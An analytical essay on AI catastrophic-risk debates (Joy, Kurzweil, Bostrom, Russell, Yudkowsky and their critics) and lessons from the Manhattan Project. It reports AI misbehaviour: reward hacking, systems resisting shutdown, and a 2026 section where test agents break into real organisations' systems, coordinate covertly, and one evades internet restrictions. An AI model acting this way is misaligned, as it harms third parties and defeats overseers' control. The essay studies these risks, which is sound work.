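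Joy was more worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics than about the computers of his time. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. He argued that the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike a bomb, an engineered organism or a tiny robot could also multiply after its release, so a small group or a single laboratory accident could do as much damage as an army.

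The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If 100,000 people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do it would be almost 10 per cent a year. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why Joy did not need to assume that many people are malicious.

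Parts of his argument relied on forecasts as bold as Kurzweil's. He thought it quite likely that within twenty years engineers would have assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, but they still don't have them. He feared that runaway assemblers might reduce the living world to dust, a scenario known as "grey goo", which now looks like one of the less urgent dangers.

Genetic engineering has come much closer to what Joy described, though knowledge alone has not been enough so far. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Practical skill is harder to copy than information, which is a reason to think that Joy exaggerated the danger of his own time. That difficulty would offer less protection if machines came to supply the skill.

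Kurzweil accepted most of this. Kurzweil (2000) said in *Promise and Peril* that he often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, and that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he rejected Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research. He wrote that people two centuries earlier would have thought it mad to live with modern nuclear arsenals, yet few people in 2000 would have wanted to return to the short and precarious lives of that time.

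Most people would probably agree with him about the past. But only survivors can make this comparison, and they would make it just as confidently if they had been very lucky. The comparison shows that the benefits were large, but it is weak evidence of how close the world came to losing them.

### How a slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous

Most of Joy's scenarios begin with malice or carelessness, but the loss-of-control argument requires neither. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), as did Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019) and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

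The argument starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. Developers usually train a system to do well on something they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they care about. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a place where it could keep circling and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

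Greater intelligence does not correct such a mistake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A more intelligent version of the boat program might understand that its designers wanted it to finish the race, but this knowledge would not give it a reason to do so.

The same small design mistake can do more damage as the system becomes more capable. Suppose a system divides 100 units of effort between two things that people need, and their benefit is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. An even split gives a benefit of 50. If the designers reward only the first thing, a weak system that can shift 10 units to it reduces the benefit to about 49, and hardly anyone notices. A system that can shift 40 units reduces the benefit to 30, and one that can shift all 50 reduces it to zero.

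People could normally correct a system's goal once they noticed it was wrong. But a capable system can work out that correction would stop it from achieving its present goal. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. It needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Money, computing power and influence are also useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to acquire them. Bostrom adds that a system which understood its situation might behave well while it was weak, and testing would then reveal little about its later behaviour.

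Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern methods make this worse. Engineers adjust an enormous number of numerical settings until a language model behaves well in training. They don't write its goals into it, and they can't read its goals from the settings. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the first machine capable of overpowering humanity would almost certainly have the wrong goals, and that people would not get a second attempt.

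*Why We Need Friendly AI* argues that confining the machine would set human ingenuity against a superhuman intelligence, and that giving the machine human values would be a better though difficult solution. Russell proposes that machines should be uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it has made a mistake. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident, so its confidence would have to be justified.

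During the 2010s many computer scientists objected that the argument rested only on logical possibility. They said nobody had estimated the probability of such a machine or explained how engineers would get from image recognition to superintelligence. The missing probability estimate is still a reasonable objection, but the missing explanation is a weaker one now that general-purpose systems write software and carry out long tasks. Language models also learn a great deal about human intentions from human writing and, unlike the boat program, usually interpret instructions sensibly. This makes misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will act on what it understands.

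Each step of the argument is plausible, and experiments have confirmed some of them on a small scale. But the conclusion that disaster is almost certain also requires that systems persistently pursue one set of goals, hide this from their developers and become powerful before anybody finds a remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for each of these claims, but none is well enough established, so near certainty would be the kind of overconfidence that critics find in Kurzweil.

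### Are the warnings a distraction?

Other critics think that both the promises and the warnings distract from more important dangers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 2015 that the singularity looked like an urban legend, since it was possible in principle and had a thrilling ending. He was more afraid that people would hand authority to machines that do not understand what they are doing, and would forget how to manage without them. His concern resembles the one in the Kaczynski passage that alarmed Joy, except that the machines he worried about are incompetent.

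The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's ideas implausible or a distraction from nearer benefits and moral problems. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". One reason for the researchers' confidence was that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door, but such reasons stop applying as the technology improves.

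Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argued in 2024 that the attempt to build AGI is already doing harm. Companies use people's writing and pictures without consent, rely on badly paid workers to label data, and gain power over everyone else. Gebru and Torres also argued that engineers can test whether a bridge or a translation program does its job, but nobody can say what tests would show that a machine meant to do everything is safe.

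Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to be a "normal technology". In a 2025 essay of that name, they argue that businesses and governments will take decades to reorganise around it, which will leave time to correct mistakes. They consider catastrophic loss of control speculative and are more concerned about inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy. They also warn that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, as a precaution against disaster, would concentrate power further.

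These critics and the loss-of-control group can't both be right about the main danger. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, unfair hiring software hardly matters compared with human survival. But a policy designed for superintelligence could create the monopolies it is meant to prevent if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The groups are closer on some practical questions. Gebru and Torres think companies should not build AGI because nobody can define or test it, and Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion because they think nobody can control its goals.

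In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments testing whether warnings about AI as a threat to human existence distract people from its immediate harms. Among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading such warnings increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. It does not show how warnings affect legislators or research funding, where money spent on one problem is not available for another.

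Social harm is not always easier to predict. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Critics of the singularity cited figures like this as evidence of the real threat, but more than a decade later the United States has seen no unemployment on that scale. The harms that Gebru and Torres describe are better established because they have already happened.

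### The warnings in *Transcendent Man*

Barry Ptolemy's documentary *Transcendent Man* brought several of these warnings to a wider audience. It follows Kurzweil on his travels and includes interviews with his critics, who accuse him of being too optimistic. According to Apple TV's synopsis, *Transcendent Man* (2011), they think the dangers of the singularity "far outweigh the benefits".

William Hurlbut, a physician at Stanford University, warns in the film of a coming tragedy and says Kurzweil lacks the caution that biology should teach. Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, describes the singularity as the point at which people lose control, after which machines might keep them on a farm. Warwick was open to the technology and had surgeons implant electronic devices in his arm.

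*The Artilect War*, a conference paper by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, predicts a war over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. He expects humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want to build them, and Terrans, who fear that artilects would exterminate people. The Terrans would have to strike before the machines became too powerful. The Cosmists would know this and arm themselves, so each side's preparations would give the other a reason to attack.

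De Garis predicts billions of deaths by extending a graph of deaths in the worst wars, which rises from about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are a very weak basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has continued the trend. His account of how fear could lead to a first strike does not depend on the graph and deserves more attention. When he wrote the paper, he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain, and he said that, like most people, he was "highly ambivalent" about artilects.

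The investor David Cowan, who saw the film at the invitation of Kurzweil's son, was not impressed by the critics. In MIT Technology Review's *Transcendent Man*, he wrote that de Garis ended up rambling about a world war over robot rights, and that Hurlbut had exposed his bias by explaining that he was a Christian. In his paper, however, de Garis expects people to fight over whether to build the machines. Hurlbut's religion does not refute his warning. The film does little to help viewers judge either man because, as Scientific American complained, it never shows anyone arguing directly with Kurzweil.

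### Do defences keep up?

Kurzweil's first reply to such warnings is that defences improve along with threats, and his example is the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, people feared that increasingly sophisticated ones might destroy the networks they infected. Programmers responded with what he calls an immune system, software that detects and removes viruses. He estimated that by 2000 the damage from viruses was much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and the internet.

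The comparison holds in several respects. The things Joy feared would copy themselves, as a virus does. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more money and can use the same technology. Advances in biology help people detect diseases and design vaccines, as well as make pathogens.

Joy, who had worked on networks for 25 years, had already considered computer viruses in his article. He pointed out that replication in a network can at worst disable machines or the network itself, whereas replication in the physical world could also do physical damage. Kurzweil answered that this difference strengthened his own argument. He said that because computer viruses rarely kill anyone, more people release them and society responds in a fairly relaxed way, and that it would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat.

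A dangerous new virus would probably prompt an intense response, but the response might come too late. Programmers usually learn about a new computer virus from the first machines it infects. They write a fix and send it to other machines within hours, and the owners of damaged machines can restore their files from a backup. Defences against biological viruses take longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the effort to stop it was as intense as Kurzweil could have hoped. Regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December, which was an extraordinary achievement, but by then the official death toll was about 1.5 million.

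Defences that improve through failure work only if people survive the failures. A technology with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an irreversible catastrophe has about an 82 per cent chance of causing none in its first twenty years. If so, someone could then truthfully report that the damage had been tiny compared with the benefits. Kurzweil's figure for viruses is therefore good evidence about recoverable damage, but not about a disaster that can happen only once.

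A defence that works well enough for one purpose can also be useless for another. Joy quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke on American plans for missile defence, which at vast expense might let through "only" a few per cent of the missiles. An email filter with that failure rate would be a success. Joy added that a defence may itself be dangerous. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed releasing tiny machines as an immune system for the whole living world, and Joy feared that they might attack what they were supposed to protect.

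Kurzweil did propose ways of preventing disasters as well as reacting to them. In one design, a self-replicating device could copy itself only after obtaining instructions from a secure central computer. This would help prevent accidents by responsible engineers, but a terrorist could build a device without this safeguard. Kurzweil conceded in his 2005 book that no defence against a hostile machine intelligence would be absolute, because a greater intelligence can find a way around any defence a lesser one devises.

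### Would merging with machines help?

For this case Kurzweil relies on his second reply, that people will have become part of the superintelligent machines and so will not face them as rivals. He expects brain-computer links to extend human thought, so machine intelligence will share human values because it will be human. The computer designer Danny Hillis gave Joy a gentler version, saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

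The order of events is a problem for this reply. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, but brain links only in the 2030s and a full merger around 2045. People would therefore have to keep advanced AI safe by other means for years before merging could help, and they might need the AI's help to design the links.

Joining a brain to a machine would not automatically give the machine the brain's goals either. Kurzweil expects the machine part to become enormously more powerful than the biological part. If the machine part had slightly wrong goals, the person joined to it might not be able to tell which thoughts were their own. Sarosiek worries about a more ordinary danger, that companies or governments could use the connection to monitor or influence what people think.

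Joy doubted that someone who had moved into a machine would still be the same person, or human in any sense that we understand. Kurzweil does not see this as a loss, so the two men disagree partly about what they want to preserve. Someone who cares about human beings as they are now may call the result extinction, while others may call it a success if human memories and values survive.

Merging would also divide people into those who had done it and those who had not. Kurzweil told Lyons that prices would fall so quickly that everyone could afford the technology, as happened with mobile phones, which went from a luxury to a common possession within a few decades. But an enhanced mind, unlike a phone, might make its first owners better at acquiring every later technology, so even a short head start could give them a lasting advantage. De Garis points out that many people would refuse to merge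 however cheap it was. His Terrans would see little difference between an artilect and a person with an artificial brain, so they would launch their first strike sooner as the number of such people grew.

### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently, this debate had little evidence about how capable AI agents behave when they can act outside a test. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

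On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

METR's findings give some support to Barrat's reading of the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the test would score them, which nobody had asked them to do. This resembles the boat program's behavior, with the important difference that these agents could cooperate and reach real computers. The loss-of-control argument also predicts such behavior, since knowing how to score well is useful to any system that training has rewarded for scoring well.

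The competing explanation is that the companies had poor security. They gave the agents hacking tasks and failed to isolate them, so it is not very surprising that the agents hacked something. Anthropic's account of misconfigured tests fits this explanation. So does the timing at OpenAI, which did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

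The UK's AI Security Institute helped to separate the two with a test run entirely in simulation, so poor security at OpenAI can't explain the result. It used an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to. The older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. However, a model might behave differently if it picks up signs that it is in a simulation, and two models are too few to show that more capable models do this more often.

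The readings are compatible, since an agent that exceeds its instructions does little harm behind good security, and poor security matters less if the agent is unlikely to try to leave. Neither reading requires a machine that wants to escape or to rule anyone, and the known facts do not show that any of these agents did. People stopped the agents and the victims could repair the damage, so in that respect the incidents resemble Kurzweil's computer viruses more than the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

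They are also an early test of his claim that defences keep up. After the July attack, OpenAI strengthened its controls and paused part of its training for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The company noticed the problem and reacted much faster than in July, but its new defences had lasted only a few weeks.

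## What does the atomic bomb project show about dangerous research?

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Many of its physicists had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy thought the project's main lesson was how naturally the work continued "after the initial impetus was removed", and he thought that the new technologies he feared could escape their inventors' control in the same way.

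### Did the reason for the bomb disappear?

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to prevent a race to build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Early in 1939 Szilard asked physicists in America and France not to publish their measurements of how many neutrons each split releases, because that number would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and others followed. In April two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office about a possible nuclear explosive.

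Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Szilard got Enrico Fermi to withhold their finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. American physicists also set up a committee to hold back papers on fission. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, judged it unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. This was one of several reasons their project stayed small. Voluntary restraint, which had failed earlier when a single leading laboratory refused to join in, succeeded only when the scientists concerned were already taking sides in a war.

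Szilard was also one of the first people to press for an American bomb. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German research. His aim in both efforts was to keep the bomb from Hitler.

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. The mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later recalled remarking that the United States would not need to use its own. An officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

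Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, left the project at the end of 1944. He had joined only because of the German threat. He is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. In a 1985 essay he described why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers.

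Joy's summary is a little too simple, because the war with Japan continued until August 1945. Roosevelt and Churchill had never promised to use the bomb only against Germany, and in September 1944 they agreed that they might use it against Japan. The reason many of the physicists had come to Los Alamos disappeared, but their governments' reasons had always been broader. Researchers who join a project for one purpose can't assume that its funders share that purpose or will stop once it has been achieved.

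Momentum helped keep the project going after Germany surrendered. Joy describes a meeting shortly after the surrender at which some physicists wondered whether to stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, argued for continuing because he thought the United Nations, which was about to be founded, ought to know that atomic weapons existed. Joy finds this reason strange and suspects that the real one was that the first test was so close. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than after the surrender. There was also political pressure, because President Truman wanted a result before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. The test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened.

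### The protests of 1945

The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Joy quotes, said that the Americans dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". This is unfair to several of the scientists, who did object but had no power to decide.

On 11 June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. Its members, who included Szilard, proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control and lead to an arms race. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August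 1949, four years after Trinity.

Five days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and two other senior physicists advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15 per cent wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in the most effective way. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender, but this was vague enough to include an attack on a real target. Szilard then collected about 70 signatures for a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and refused them. The petition was dated 17 July, the day after Trinity, and Truman probably never saw it.

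Most of these scientists did not object until the bomb was nearly ready. A handful of physicists could have delayed the whole field in 1939 by keeping their findings secret. By 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Rotblat's departure did not delay it.

After the war, Oppenheimer helped draft a proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought Baruch's changes had doomed the plan but Stalin would almost certainly have rejected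 it even without them. If Rhodes is right, the scientists could not have prevented the arms race just by planning for it earlier.

### "Technically sweet"

At the 1954 hearing that ended his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, though this remark, his best known about scientific temptation, is often quoted out of context.

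In October 1949 a government advisory committee that Oppenheimer chaired opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Two members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Truman ordered the work to go ahead anyway. The early designs looked unlikely to work, but in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that Oppenheimer described as so elegant that nobody could argue with it.

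The hydrogen bomb is a better example of the remark than the atomic bomb, though critics who apply it to the atomic bomb have some basis, because Oppenheimer added that it had been the same with that one. The committee's moral objections to the hydrogen bomb were as strong in 1951 as in 1949, and only the quality of the design had changed. This suggests that some of the earlier restraint depended on the belief that the weapon wouldn't work. Scientists who oppose a project partly because they think it is impossible may find it hard to keep opposing it after somebody succeeds.

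### Could the bomb have set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the heat of the bomb started enough of these reactions, they might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too, and the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the project.

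Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. Bethe said he had studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. He called the whole idea "absolute nonsense". He said his only worry at the Trinity test was that a part he had helped design might fail. James Conant, a senior adviser to the project, was less calm. The flash lasted longer than he had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

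Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after Trinity, in a secret report, LA-602. A fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Fusion produces fast-moving nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons. The electrons radiate this energy, and most of it escapes because air is transparent to the radiation. The three physicists calculated the ratio of losses to gains at different temperatures. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the value that made a spreading fire more likely. In one version, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted every time they hit each other.

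Even so, losses always exceeded gains. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at a temperature of around 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to split about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that no self-sustaining reaction was "likely to be started". The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

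Physicists later confirmed the result. At Teller's request, Gregory Breit's group repeated the analysis in 1951, before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory showed that even the oceans could not burn. Burning them would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb hundreds of thousands of times larger than any ever built.

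### Three in a million

Joy says that a revised calculation had reduced the danger of destroying the world to "a three-in-a-million chance". The number comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck reported that Compton had set it as a limit and would let the project proceed only if the chance was lower. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller than Joy's figure. Bethe said that Compton had never seen the proper calculations.

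Nobody has shown how any physicist could have arrived at such a probability. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, and a ratio of 1.6 doesn't translate into a chance of disaster. So Compton's figure, if Buck reported him correctly, is best understood as the risk he would accept.

Accepting a chance of up to three in a million of killing everyone raises a moral question. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths, without counting later generations. A few physicists and officials accepted whatever risk there was on behalf of people who knew nothing about it. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, but by July 1945 the Nazi threat was gone. The scientists could have waited for a more thorough check without much harm to the project's original purpose, although waiting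 might have prolonged the war with Japan.

Bethe was right about the physics, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan prints, suspects that Bethe later played down how much doubt there had been. The Nobel prizewinning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe in 1946, before the first underwater test. Bridgman thought any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. He expected the public to turn against science if it learned that scientists had been careless.

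The main danger in such a case may be a mistake in the calculation, as Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in a 2010 paper on very unlikely disasters. Suppose a calculation shows that a disaster is impossible, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error. If the chance of disaster given such an error is 1 in 100, the overall risk is 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. Rechecking the arithmetic cannot reduce this risk much if the error lies in something nobody has thought of.

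### Castle Bravo

American weapons scientists made an error of this kind on 1 March 1954, when they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Experiment in Annihilation* cites newspaper reports from April 1954 that the designers had expected four to six megatons (millions of tons of TNT equivalent) and got about fourteen. The official figure is 15.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and assumed that the more plentiful lithium-7 would do almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, which produced more tritium and more neutrons. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

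The designers were among the best physicists in the world and had the results of earlier tests. Their mistake shows that Ord's worry about hidden errors is realistic. The experts were right about the atmosphere and wrong about lithium, but Ord has warned against concluding from this that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50 per cent.

The two calculations also had different aims. For the atmosphere, the physicists tried to find the worst that could happen, so they overstated how readily nitrogen reacts. At Bikini, the designers used their best estimate of the yield and left out a reaction they thought unimportant. A worst-case estimate can still be reliable despite quite large errors, because it already allows for them. People who want reassurance about a catastrophic risk should ask for a worst-case estimate.

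### Does the comparison fit AI?

The atomic bomb's only purpose was to destroy, so nobody outside the military would have missed it. But AI systems write software and help diagnose diseases, and people would lose those benefits by giving them up. Joy recognised this problem with his own comparison. He thought nuclear technology had divided fairly clearly into civilian and military uses but genetics, nanotechnology and robotics did not, so controlling them would interfere with ordinary business.

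He also noted that governments had developed nuclear weapons, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. In 1945 Truman could have stopped the American project with one order. No company can stop AI research, because its competitors would continue, but a government still has power over the companies in its territory. Government control did not give the public a say in the Manhattan Project. Most of Congress knew nothing about it, and Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

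Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, "can be freely copied" and don't need to be mined or refined. This is only partly true of today's AI. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and chip factories and data centres are in some ways easier to watch than uranium mines. But a finished model is a file that a thief could copy, and some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. The bomb required scarce materials, yet spies at Los Alamos still passed its design to the Soviet Union.

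AI researchers should worry most that they understand their subject less well than the bomb's physicists did. Physicists in 1945 were unsure how large the Trinity explosion would be. Their bets ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and Oppenheimer chose 300 tons, though the bomb released more than 20,000. But they understood nuclei and radiation well enough to calculate a limit on any nuclear reaction in the air. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent machine would do, so nobody can write a report like LA-602 about one. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, said in 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Even the lower figure is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Other experts reject Hinton's estimate, which is a personal judgement, but they cannot refute it by calculation as Bethe refuted Teller.

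Joy's last contrast was that his own time had no war and no "implacable enemy". He thought habit, curiosity and the economic system were driving the research instead. If so, AI companies have a weaker excuse than the Manhattan Project had for risking other people's lives. Companies and politicians who want to move faster often answer that China has taken Germany's place.

### Was it wrong to build the bomb?

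Defenders of the project usually call it a reasonable precaution. Germany had excellent physicists, had discovered fission and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. Nobody in 1942 could safely assume that Hitler would fail to get a bomb. People should judge the decision by what its makers knew, and by that standard the defence is strong. But it justifies starting the project much better than continuing it in the final months, after the discovery in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb.

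Another defence is that the bomb prevented a third world war. The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945 on anything like the scale of the world wars, and fear of nuclear weapons is a plausible reason. But historians can't test what would have happened without those weapons, and several crises came close to disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer talked him out of it. Even if deterrence did work, it was because more than one country had the bomb, so it offers little support for using superintelligence to dominate every rival.

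Defenders also argue that if one country abstains, another will build the technology. The history of the bomb supports both sides of this argument. The Soviet Union did build a bomb, and probably would have eventually even without the American project. But its first bomb was largely a copy of the American design, so the American project helped it build one sooner. Germany, the rival that had justified the race, decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war, so the Americans had no one to race against for most of the Manhattan Project.

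Hinton has given the same excuse for his own work. In 2023, after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his work, but that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about technical sweetness when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, but he had stopped by then. After winning the Nobel Prize in 2024, he said that he did not feel guilty, because he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but that he feared the result.

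Unlike Rotblat, Hinton had no single moment when the purpose of his work disappeared. For decades he was trying to understand learning, with systems too weak to threaten anyone, and he changed his mind when the systems improved faster than he expected. Researchers in that position need to decide in advance what result would make them stop, as Rotblat in effect did by joining only to counter Germany.

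### A Manhattan Project for AI

Since 2024 some Americans have used the bomb project as a model. In November of that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. In his order, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

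The two plans share a slogan but differ in their aims. The commission wanted the country to win a race to AGI, whereas the Genesis Mission mainly applies AI to problems in fields such as energy and medicine. The mission's supporters invoke the Manhattan Project's reputation for speed and scale. Joy's argument about what happened to the project's purpose applies far more directly to the commission's proposal.

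*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. It starts from two assumptions that supporters of a race already make, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, compared that advantage to the one nuclear weapons bring. The paper doesn't try to show that superintelligence is possible or likely to escape control.

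If the assumption is true, they argue, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence, because the new machine might disable its nuclear weapons. Either country might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to hide the project, though the electricity and chips would be hard to conceal. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Strict secrecy could make an attack more likely, since a rival that could steal the technology might have less reason to attack.

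A country that avoided war would still have to control the machine. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, because slower progress would let others catch up, and that rapid progress leaves the least time to develop methods of control. If control succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

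This is a strong reply to people who expect a sudden and decisive victory, but it has little force against those who want a steady lead in useful AI, as Katzke and Futerman accept. The history of the bomb also gives some reason to doubt that rivals would attack. Stalin responded to four years of American nuclear monopoly with spies and a crash programme of his own rather than an attack. But the early American bomb was not decisive in Katzke and Futerman's sense, because the country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

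Their main conclusion is that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table uses their illustrative numbers to show how good each outcome is for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
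| Country races | 2 | 1 |

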